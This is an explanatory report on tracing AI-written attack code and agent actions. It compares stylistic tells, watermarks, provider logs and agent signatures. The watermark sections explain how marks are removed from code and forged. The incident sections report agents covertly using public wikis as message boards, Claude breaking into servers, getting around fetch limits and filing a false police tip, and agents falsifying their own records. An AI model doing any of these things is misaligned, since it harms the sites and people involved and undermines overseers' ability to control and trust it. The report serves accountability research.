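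Product traces are easier still to fake. Anyone can type a `[citation:N]` marker, name a file after DeepSeek or add a line crediting Claude. These traces are valuable when they are accidents, and an analyst can't always tell whether they are. (People can remove or forge watermarks too, with varying difficulty.)

### People posing as agents

A person can pass as an AI simply by claiming to be one. Peter Girnus, an American product manager, posed as "Agent #847,291" on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and posted a manifesto about the end of the age of humans. According to Euronews (2026), it became one of the site's most viral posts. Girnus revealed the joke himself. The article also reports security researchers' claims that an attacker could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform". If so, a person might have written even a post that came from a genuine agent's account.

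Forgers gained a more serious opportunity in September 2026, when collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers published the posts for anyone to download, which let others check their work but also gave forgers plenty of examples to copy.

Volunteers soon began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes one researcher who told his own AI agent to search for the odd names those agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. The volunteers say they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to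 any company.

Fake agent posts also appeared on public sites after the report. In one case, somebody added invented text to the end of a real transcript. This kind of forgery is particularly hard to catch by searching for names and phrases, because the real part passes every check and makes the false part more believable. Comparing the text with an archived original would expose the addition, but analysing its style might not.

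Dates also help expose fakes, because a forger could not have copied the published posts before the report came out on 4 September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes nearly 30 edits that agents made to a high-school chemistry wiki between May and July. If the wiki's own server recorded those dates, the edits can't have been modelled on the report. A post that appeared a week after the report deserves much more suspicion, even if its style is identical.

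AI agents, like people, can forge evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of their own records.

### Who gains from a false AI tell?

Someone who wants to disown an act has a motive to fake the tells. An employee who copied a customer database could leave a script full of docstrings and some notes that read like an agent's reasoning, then say that the company's AI assistant had malfunctioned. A company could blame an autonomous agent for something a manager ordered. Someone who really did use an agent doesn't need to forge anything, because they can leave out the instruction they gave it. The excuse works best on people who assume that whether an agent acted autonomously settles who is responsible.

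A competitor of Heron's provider could imitate Heron's habits in an attack to make the provider look reckless, or a hostile government could do so to provoke restrictions on the provider. Most of the gain would come from the first headlines, so the forgery would not have to survive a long investigation. The risk is that exposure would damage the forger far more than the false accusation had damaged the provider.

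Olympic Destroyer's makers had both motives, since blaming Lazarus also drew attention away from themselves. Investigators do not appear to have proved that AI tells were planted in any publicly known intrusion. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful forgery would be recorded as an ordinary AI attack.

Because tells can be forged, people who did use AI can also dismiss genuine ones as planted. An investigator can test either explanation by asking what a forger would have needed to know, and when. DeepSeek's citation markers were easy to copy once Arctic Wolf had described them. If a malware collection received a file containing the markers before then, a forger would have had to learn about them some other way and expect analysts to notice them.

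## Would watermarks serve accountability better?

Investigators can calculate a watermark's false-alarm rate in advance, which they can't do for tells. Watermarks work best on long passages of prose and when the provider cooperates. They are much weaker on code, which is what investigators usually have, and the ones now in use are not meant to identify a customer.

### How a green-list watermark works

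Much later research builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, which the software around it converts into a probability. The watermark adjusts the scores first:

1. The software feeds the token just written into a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A secret key can be part of the input.
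2. It uses this number to divide the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It picks the next token in the usual way, then repeats the process with a new division.

The bonus tips the choice towards a green token when several tokens would do equally well, but changes almost nothing when only one makes sense. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", whichever list it is on.

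A detector doesn't need the model. It repeats the divisions, counts the green tokens and calculates

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, *g* is the number of green tokens, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text without the watermark should contain about *γT* green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count would differ from *γT* by chance. So *z* is how many standard deviations the count is above *γT*.

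In a 200-token passage with *γ* = 0.5, about 100 tokens should be green if there is no watermark, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 140 are green, *z* is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a passage as watermarked if *z* is above 4, which ordinary text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. They tested this on watermarked 200-token passages that a model had written in the style of news articles. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

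Those two rates give a likelihood ratio of about 33,000, compared with 9 for the docstrings in the invented example earlier. The difference matters most when investigators have many files to check. If none of the 6,360 files from UAT-10147's server carried a given watermark, this test would produce about 0.2 false alarms on average across all of them. Chauhan and Nur's style-based detector wrongly flagged 24% of the human-written code in its evaluation.

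The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw, and repeated text violates that assumption. Suppose a person writes a 20-token query in which 13 tokens happen to be green, giving an unremarkable *z* of 1.3. If the person pastes the query 32 times, as someone or something did in LONGSTREAM, 416 of the 640 tokens are green and *z* rises to 7.6. A naive detector would then attribute human code to a model with high confidence. To prevent this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each repeated pair of tokens only once.

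### Why code is hard to mark

A watermark can only affect a model's choice of token when more than one token is plausible. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token dominates. Code has low entropy because its grammar and the names already in use often determine what comes next. After the first few characters of a standard loop, a person and a model usually write the same thing.

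Suppose only 30 of 200 tokens of code allow a real choice, and the watermark makes 27 of those green. The watermark doesn't change the other 170, so about half of them, 85, are green by chance. That makes 112 green tokens, 12 more than the 100 expected in unmarked text, and *z* is only 12/7.1, or about 1.7. Unmarked text would score that high more than 4% of the time.

A detector that scores only the 30 free tokens does much better on the same code, because the 170 forced tokens no longer add noise. Without a watermark, 15 of the 30 would be green on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The detector counts 27, so *z* is about 4.4.

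SWEET, a method Lee, Hong and colleagues introduced in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), adds the bonus to green-list tokens only where entropy is above a threshold, and its detector counts only tokens at those positions. This also helps keep the watermark from breaking the code. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary green-list method broke a program by leading the model to write `mean` instead of `sum`.

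Lee and colleagues tested both methods with StarCoder, an open model for programming, on a standard set of short Python problems. Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4% of them. With the ordinary method it solved 29.6%, and the detector caught 40% of the marked programs. With SWEET it solved 32.6%, and the detector caught 84%. On a harder set, detection fell to 38% with SWEET and 15% with the ordinary method.

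However, these figures allow false alarms on up to 5% of human-written programs. At that rate, a positive result from SWEET has a likelihood ratio of at least 17 on the first set and 8 on the second. That is useful evidence, but closer in strength to a good tell than to the watermark in the news articles. The programs were also very short (the human solutions averaged 57 tokens), and a longer script would give the detector more tokens to count.

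Another drawback for investigators is that SWEET's detector has to run a language model, ideally with the original prompt, to identify the high-entropy tokens. Lee and colleagues report that it still works without the prompt, or with a smaller model in place of the one that wrote the code.

Many of the free choices in a program are in its comments. According to *Code Acrostic* (2025), deleting the comments greatly reduces detection by SWEET and by EWD, another leading method for low-entropy text. Much of the watermark is therefore in the comments, along with many of the tells, so an intruder who deletes the comments weakens both kinds of evidence.

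### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published the SynthID-Text method in *Nature* in 2024. The method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes the source of randomness that the software uses to pick each token. The software draws several plausible candidates according to the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher value advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner of the tournament becomes the next token.

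A detector with the keys recalculates these values for a finished text and averages them. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. If all the candidates are the same token, as often happens in code, the tournament doesn't affect which token is chosen.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models, with the detector set to allow 1% false alarms. The detector caught 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On solutions to 364 programming problems, it did barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

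These results may be too pessimistic for incident work. Fewer than 1% of one model's programs reached 200 tokens, whereas a script with a help menu, coloured messages and a docstring for every function would be much longer and contain more free choices. But Nemecek and colleagues tested unedited output, and an attack script may have been edited several times. Nobody appears to have published a test of SynthID-Text on real attack scripts.

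### Marks that identify a customer

The watermarks described so far convey only whether they are present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a short message. For example, the message can determine which tokens the software favours at each step, and a detector can then recover the message from the pattern.

*MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark designed to trace malicious code. The watermark hides a 24-bit number in the code to identify the user, which allows for about 16.8 million users. To make it harder to remove, MCGMark skips comments and variable names and uses only parts of the program that are less convenient to change. It also restricts the model to fairly probable tokens so that the code still works.

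Ning and colleagues wrote 406 prompts asking for malicious functions, based on published cases of model-written malware and on popular malware projects on GitHub. Across three models, they embedded the full number within 400 tokens about 85% of the time. They also report that the watermark held up well in 1,200 attempts to modify the code. That is promising, but they tested common modifications, and an attacker who expects a watermark can go beyond those.

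A mark like this would do more for accountability than any tell because it leads to an account, but it would not settle who is responsible. In the museum case, the mark would have pointed to Dunmore, whose account key a former contractor had stolen. Ning and colleagues mark all code, because harmless code can end up in malware. But if a criminal copies part of a marked program that an honest customer published, the mark in the malware identifies that customer.

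*SynMark* (2026) describes a newer multi-bit watermarking method for code and notes that watermarks have one advantage over generation logs because they stay with code when people reuse it. Its tests used 8-bit messages, which allow only 256 values, enough to record a model version but far too few to identify individual customers.

A provider could also identify customers without a hidden message by giving each one a different key and later checking which key matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat, but outsiders cannot verify this.

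### Removing a watermark from code

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that someone would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove their watermark. In their example, someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000, all of them green. Each change turns at most two tokens red, because a token also determines which tokens count as green in the next position. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a *z* of at least 6.3.

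Real text starts with far fewer green tokens. In the 200-token passage with 140 green ones, turning 12 of them red is enough to bring *z* below 4. In the code example, where the detector scores only 30 tokens, turning two red is enough. Renaming one variable that appears throughout a script could easily do that.

Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, were the first to study how robust existing watermarks are in model-written Python. They called for more resilient methods and suggested putting the mark in the code's syntax tree instead of its wording. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) then showed that ordinary obfuscation tools defeat watermarks whose lists of favored tokens depend on the preceding few tokens. This is a problem for investigators because malware authors already use such tools.

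Newer watermarks survive edits to the code better. For *CLASP* (2025), researchers renamed some or all of a program's variables, made up to three random changes to its structure and, in a harder test, had GPT-4o rewrite it. They still recovered more of the hidden message than with rival methods. *SynMark* also reports better recovery after renaming and restructuring. But earlier methods are easy to beat, and GPT-4o is far behind the models an attacker could use now. *RoCoMark* (2026), published in November, still describes rewriting by a language model as a pressing research problem. One reason it gives is that designers train watermarks to withstand simple, predictable changes, while a real model rewrites code in many other ways.

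Compilation is likely to damage a watermark more than any of this, though part of it might survive in long printed messages or in the docstrings of packaged Python.

### Is a permanent watermark possible?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without badly damaging the quality of the output.

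The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can make small random changes that often leave it good. It also assumes that enough of these changes can lead from one good output to practically any other. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the result is close to a random choice from all the good outputs, so it is no more likely to carry the watermark than unmarked text is. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Zhang and colleagues used this attack on three existing text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's, and removed all of them with only a small loss of quality.

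*Disappearing Ink* argues that these assumptions don't directly fit code, because an attacker has to keep the program working. A random change is much more likely to break a program than to spoil an essay. It may also be impossible to get from one working version to another through small changes that each leave the program working. But quality is in some ways easier to judge for code, because a criminal can run the script on a test machine and see whether it still copies the database.

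The theorem shows that a determined attacker can remove a watermark, but not how many will try. Many of the attackers in published cases didn't even delete leftover chatbot text. A watermark could catch such attackers, although tells often catch them already.

### Forged watermarks

Anyone who has the key can watermark any text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, also refers to watermark stealing, an attack that doesn't require the key. The attacker sends the model many requests, works out from the answers which tokens the watermark favours in which contexts, and writes new text using those tokens. This is much more work than typing a fake `[citation:N]` marker.

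Most forgers could more easily use text that carries a genuine watermark. If the museum's thief had Heron document a handwritten script, the comments would carry a genuine watermark as well as Heron's habits. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A thief who wanted to incriminate Heron could also paste a long passage of its output into the script as a comment.

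Some watermark designs let anyone use a public key to check for a mark, but only the holder of a private key can create one. Such designs would make marks much harder to forge from scratch, but they would not prevent someone from asking the model to produce output with a real mark.

### Which models carry a watermark today?

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of it that users could not turn off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 marked models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark applies in the Claude apps, Claude Code and the API (the interface other software uses to call the model), and when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

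On six of the older models, the watermark may be missing if customers who write their own software change settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. An intruder running an agent through the API could change that setting without knowing that it affects the watermark.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but not released it, partly out of concern that people could easily remove the mark and that detection would weigh more heavily on non-native speakers who use AI to help them write. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft are among about 190 organisations that have since signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic expects the other major developers that signed to introduce their own watermarks. In September, Nemecek and colleagues still described SynthID-Text as the only text watermark of its kind in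 use at consumer scale.

It is hard to establish how much of this applies to code. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because the mark can only affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. Providers could also switch the watermark off where entropy is below some threshold, but none has disclosed whether it does this or for how much of its output.

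Google believed that Gemini had not written the zero-day exploit it found in May, possibly because it had checked the script for its own watermark and found none. The absence of a mark would have been weak evidence, because the mark is faint in code and the criminals may have edited the script or used Gemini outside the consumer products.

### Who can run the detector?

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, the media, independent researchers and some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic's examples don't include security companies, which carry out most of the investigations described here. Each provider also has its own keys, and there is no shared service for checking text against all of them, so an investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a script would have to ask every provider in turn.

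Investigators can't solve this problem by looking for the pattern themselves. Desyatirikov tested something easier, whether an outsider could tell that Claude has a watermark at all. A published test found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. Desyatirikov then designed a new test in which the model completed a sentence by choosing one of four fruits. The sentence contained a 40-digit number, and only its last digit changed. Without a watermark, the digit should have little effect on the choice of fruit, but a watermark that depends on the preceding tokens would favour different fruits after different digits.

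The average share of answers naming Fable's favourite fruit varied by up to 57 percentage points depending on the final digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. After Anthropic watermarked one of them, Sonnet 5, its figure rose from 12 to 47 points, and its preferences followed much the same pattern as Fable's. This is good evidence that the test detected the watermark. However, an unmarked model from another company varied by 59 points in a similar test, and Haiku 4.5 hardly changed after Anthropic watermarked it. Fable also refused many requests, much more often after some final digits than others. The rules set in advance did not allow for this pattern of refusals, so the result for Fable was inconclusive.

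The matching patterns suggest that several Claude models share the same keys. If so, a positive result would point to Anthropic but not to a specific Claude model. Even a perfect version of Desyatirikov's test would only show that a model has a watermark. An investigator needs the provider's detector to find out whether a particular script carries the watermark.

### Downloadable models

The software that picks tokens applies the watermark, so whoever runs that software controls whether the text gets one. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can use software that doesn't add a watermark, and then there is none to remove.

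Developers can instead train a model to imitate watermarked text, so that the pattern becomes part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An early draft of the EU's code recommended such marks for downloadable models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Users could not then avoid the watermark just by choosing different software. But a user who can retrain the model may be able to remove the watermark that way, and a criminal could keep using a model released before such marks existed.

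Downloadable models without watermarks also weaken watermarks on hosted models. An attacker can have a marked model write a difficult exploit and then have an unmarked model on a home computer rewrite it. The absence of a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a script. Tells have an advantage here because a downloaded model has habits of style whether or not its developer cooperates.

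### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and to make the output detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

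The duty does not cover source code, including scripts, database queries and configuration files, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July. The Commission reasons that the law exists to protect people from deception, and code is meant for computers. The exclusion may extend to comments in ordinary language if they are an integral part of the code. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* lists source code among the exclusions that the final guidelines made explicit.

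The exclusions also cover most of what an agent produces during an intrusion. The Commission does not require marks on an agent's web requests, its intermediate reasoning or messages that only other machines will read. The thousands of lines of agent monologue in Hugging Face's logs were long enough for a watermark to be useful, if the model had one, but these guidelines do not require providers to mark such text.

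Providers can rely on the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The law firm Freshfields reports that the code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens and treats internal logging as optional. Many phishing e-mails and ransom notes are shorter than that. Watermarks work best on long documents, such as the nine-part attack guide that Talos found and the 80-page audit in Unit 42's ransomware case. If a model wrote most of the audit and its provider had watermarked the text, a detector should easily find the watermark, unless the attacker had the text rewritten.

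The law requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account, so a mark need not be permanent. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept that no text watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it. They propose that providers certify their detectors' performance before release and recalibrate the detectors afterwards. For forensic work, published error rates would be more useful than a general promise of robustness.

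EU policy also discourages marks that identify customers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the marking duty focuses on the artificial origin of content, "not on who created the content", and providers should not process information about the creator to fulfil it. A provider that wanted to use something like MCGMark would need another justification. This restriction protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also makes watermarks designed to comply with the duty unlikely to lead investigators to an attacker.

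California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the act applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer the public a free detection tool. The marking rules don't cover text or code. The EU's rules go considerably further on text, although a quotation on the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* page describes them as aligned with the act.

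None of these rules prevents a provider from marking code voluntarily, and Anthropic applies its watermark to any text Claude generates. An investigator may therefore find a mark in a script's comments, but can't rely on finding one.

### Tells and watermarks compared

Watermarks are better evidence than tells when a provider has marked a long text and nobody has rewritten it. For a short or compiled program, or one written by a downloaded model, an investigator usually has to rely on tells and other evidence.

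| | Tells | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have to cooperate? | No | Yes, to add the mark and usually to check for it |
| Is the false-positive rate known? | Rarely, and it changes with the kind of code | It can be calculated for unmarked text, but providers have not published rates for their deployed detectors |
| Coverage | Any model, including downloaded ones, if its habits show | Marked models only; strongest in long prose and weak in code |
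| Survival of editing | Comments and layout are easy to remove, mistakes less so | Often survives light editing of long prose; renaming, deleting comments or rewriting can remove it from code |
| Survival of compilation | Printed messages and some errors survive | Probably little, apart from any mark in long printed text |
| Resistance to forgery | Low; anyone can type or copy them | Hard to forge from scratch, but anyone can ask a marked model to edit a text |
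| Who can check? | Anyone with the artefact | Usually the provider and those it allows to use its detector |
| What is identified? | Possible AI authorship, sometimes a product | Usually a provider's involvement; a customer account only with a special design such as MCGMark |

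## Which records can establish who is responsible?

A tell can suggest that a model wrote a script, but not who was using the model. To establish who is responsible, investigators have to trace the script or action to a machine, then to an account, and then to whoever controlled the account. Different parties usually hold the records they need. The victim has server logs, the provider has the model's inputs and outputs, and the operator may have a transcript on a laptop.

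### Four kinds of evidence from a German wiki

In late May 2026, AI agents began using DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents left about 17,000 posts there and about 1,000 on other sites, and shared answers to timed research tasks.

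Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, whose report collusion.wiki published on 4 September, had to work out from the outside whose agents these were. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the team could rebuild them from the text preserved in the wiki's edit history.

There was little doubt that agents had written the posts. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, report that the users called themselves and one another agents, worked at superhuman speed and concentrated on the kind of question that AI companies use in evaluations. Von Arx and colleagues then had several reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's, and the company later supplied another. From weakest to strongest, they are:

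1. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, and about half suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". This gave the researchers a company to investigate. But anyone can type a name, and models sometimes misstate which company made them.
2. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies use it too. If a fifth of the other possible operators would have chosen Azure (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is at most 5. The number of edits doesn't raise it much, because one operator's choice of cloud service can account for all of them.
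3. Visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI knew about the agents and was able to stop them. However, a batch of tests could also have ended by itself, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, lists a last flurry of edits on 1 and 2 July.
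4. On 5 September, as Satter reported, OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. A company has little reason to admit this falsely, and OpenAI could compare the posts with its own records.

Until OpenAI's acknowledgement, the evidence was consistent with the company being only the provider. A customer could have run the agents through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI's staff could have noticed, looked at the wiki and closed the customer's account. That would have produced much the same addresses and the same sudden stop. The names and exam-like tasks made this less likely, but only OpenAI's statement established that it was also the operator.

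None of the four items identifies the model or establishes who at OpenAI knew what. An address shows that someone on the company's network saw the wiki in June, but not who it was or whom they told. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, points out that OpenAI's statement didn't settle this either. OpenAI said it had kept quiet because it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research matter to describe in technical publications. The Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, went through its process for security incidents.

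### Sites that nobody could trace

For most of the sites found later, investigators had only the weaker kinds of evidence. According to Reuters, many matched strings of data from the German wiki with identical strings elsewhere, found similar usernames, or noticed agents working on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some traced activity to Azure addresses.

Such a match can show that the same agents, or agents given the same task, probably used both sites. But it connects them to OpenAI only through the German wiki, and it is weaker evidence for posts made after the wiki report came out, because forgers could copy from the report. Axios noted in September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and that volunteers could read the agents' posts but not see who was running the agents.

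Third parties sometimes hold useful records. Nolan reports that one researcher linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page showed agents requesting a single news address tens of thousands of times. The requests also left some of the agents' database queries in a log that anyone could read.

Site owners can establish more than volunteers can because they have complete server logs. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that Wikimedia discovered this itself, not through OpenAI. *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (WinFuture, 2026) describes Wikimedia's findings more cautiously, as indications.

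### How Anthropic traced a false murder tip

Investigators can also start from a provider's logs and find a victim who hasn't noticed anything. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

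The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The two records together leave almost no doubt about what happened. Anthropic was both provider and operator, so there was no customer to identify.

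The police would have struggled to trace the tip on their own. A web form typically records little more than the text, the time and an internet address, and this text came from something posing as a possible witness. The police also had no reason to investigate a message that had gone to spam.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip itself, but only after more than two months. The most likely reason is that Anthropic was searching for something else. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three break-ins but missed a set of relevant transcripts. In August, Anthropic noticed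 the omission and found a fourth break-in, from January.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had uncovered nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. A model filling in a form during a task that was supposed to involve web pages would hardly stand out in such a search, even if the log were complete.

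Anthropic disclosed the behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The report divides the cases into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching pages.

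Anthropic notified every government agency involved but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. Outsiders can check the Philadelphia case, unlike those involving unnamed agencies, because the police described it publicly from their own records.

### Can anyone check a provider's account?

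In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders could look for in their own logs.

The objection was fair, because Anthropic could calculate the 80 to 90% figure from its transcripts but readers could not repeat the calculation. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is far lower, and nobody outside the company had the data to check it.

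The report may still be right. A provider can see prompts, accounts and often payment details that no victim can, and it has legitimate reasons to protect customers' data and avoid warning the attackers. Its logs can show that an agent ran most of the commands, but linking an account to the Chinese state requires evidence about the people behind it.

Giving outside investigators access to the logs is a partial remedy. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face incident, and stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI set the terms of the review. Nolan reports that it covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that the investigators' access was "entirely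 at OpenAI's discretion", which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Regulators could demand records without a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but wouldn't say when it arrived. The rules also may not fully cover such a case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly.

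### Transcripts on the attacker's computer

Investigators depend less on the provider if they recover the operator's copy of the conversation. Coding agents such as Claude Code save a transcript of each session on the user's machine, with timestamped prompts and commands. The prompt logs that Cisco Talos analysed came from such machines.

In February 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported that it had found a hacker's conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government agencies. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved. The conversations showed what the hacker had asked for, which a docstring can't show, but they did not reveal the hacker's name.

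A recovered transcript is especially useful for distinguishing how autonomously the AI acted from who is responsible. It can show whether a person approved every command or gave a single instruction and left, as the museum thief did. But it is usually an ordinary text file that its owner can edit, so investigators should compare it with copies held by others.

Suppose the police search the home of the former contractor who stole Dunmore's account key and find a laptop containing the instruction to copy the donor list. Heron's provider recorded the same session under Dunmore's account, and the museum's server log shows the same commands arriving at the same times. The provider's record alone would have incriminated the auction house. With the laptop, investigators can see that the session ran somewhere else, although they would still have to show that the contractor was using it.

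Matching the records is easy only if they share something distinctive. The companies in the Hugging Face case connected their investigations through credentials and a server name. Defenders can also plant a canary token, a unique string, in a decoy file in advance. An agent that reads the file will normally send the string to its provider in its next call to the model. The victim can then ask the provider to search for that string, which is much quicker than searching for suspicious behaviour.

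### Co-author lines and commit histories

Some records are voluntary labels, such as the co-author line that Claude Code adds by default to a commit (a set of changes saved in the version-control system Git). Because users can turn this off, the label helps keep track of AI-written code from honest programmers but proves little when the code comes from an attacker.

A line crediting an AI tool records authorship but doesn't establish who is responsible for the code. The Linux kernel project separates the two. It asks contributors to credit AI help with an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and model. It forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify the right to submit the code, and it holds the human contributor fully responsible for the code.

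The commit history may be more revealing than the labels. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that edited Wikipedia until editors blocked it. A kill switch stopped the agent once but failed the second time. An editor found evidence in the agent's GitHub commits that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If the editor read the commits correctly, a person deliberately changed how the agent would behave, which matters for establishing responsibility.

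### Signatures and identifiers for agents

A website can't normally tell which company's agent is visiting it, because a browser's description of itself is just text. When ChatGPT agent visited Willison's website, its request described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, but also contained a cryptographic signature and the address `https://chatgpt.com`.

OpenAI creates such signatures with a private key and publishes the matching public key in an online directory. A website can fetch that key and check that the signature is valid for the request. A valid signature is very hard to fake without the private key, unlike a username on a wiki.

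The signature identifies the provider but doesn't show which customer was using the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control what it does. To find the customer, the website's owner would have to give OpenAI the time and details of the request and ask it to check its logs.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) recommended identifiers that would show people when they were dealing with an agent and could carry information about who was responsible for it. These would help when a shopping agent orders the wrong goods, but much less after an intrusion, because an intruder can run a downloaded model on their own software and leave the identifier out, or steal access to an agent registered to somebody else. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but only if they could tell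 which visitors were agents.

### How long should providers keep logs?

None of these methods works if the logs are gone. Anthropic told the police about the false tip after 81 days and found the January break-in more than six months after it happened. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have found neither.

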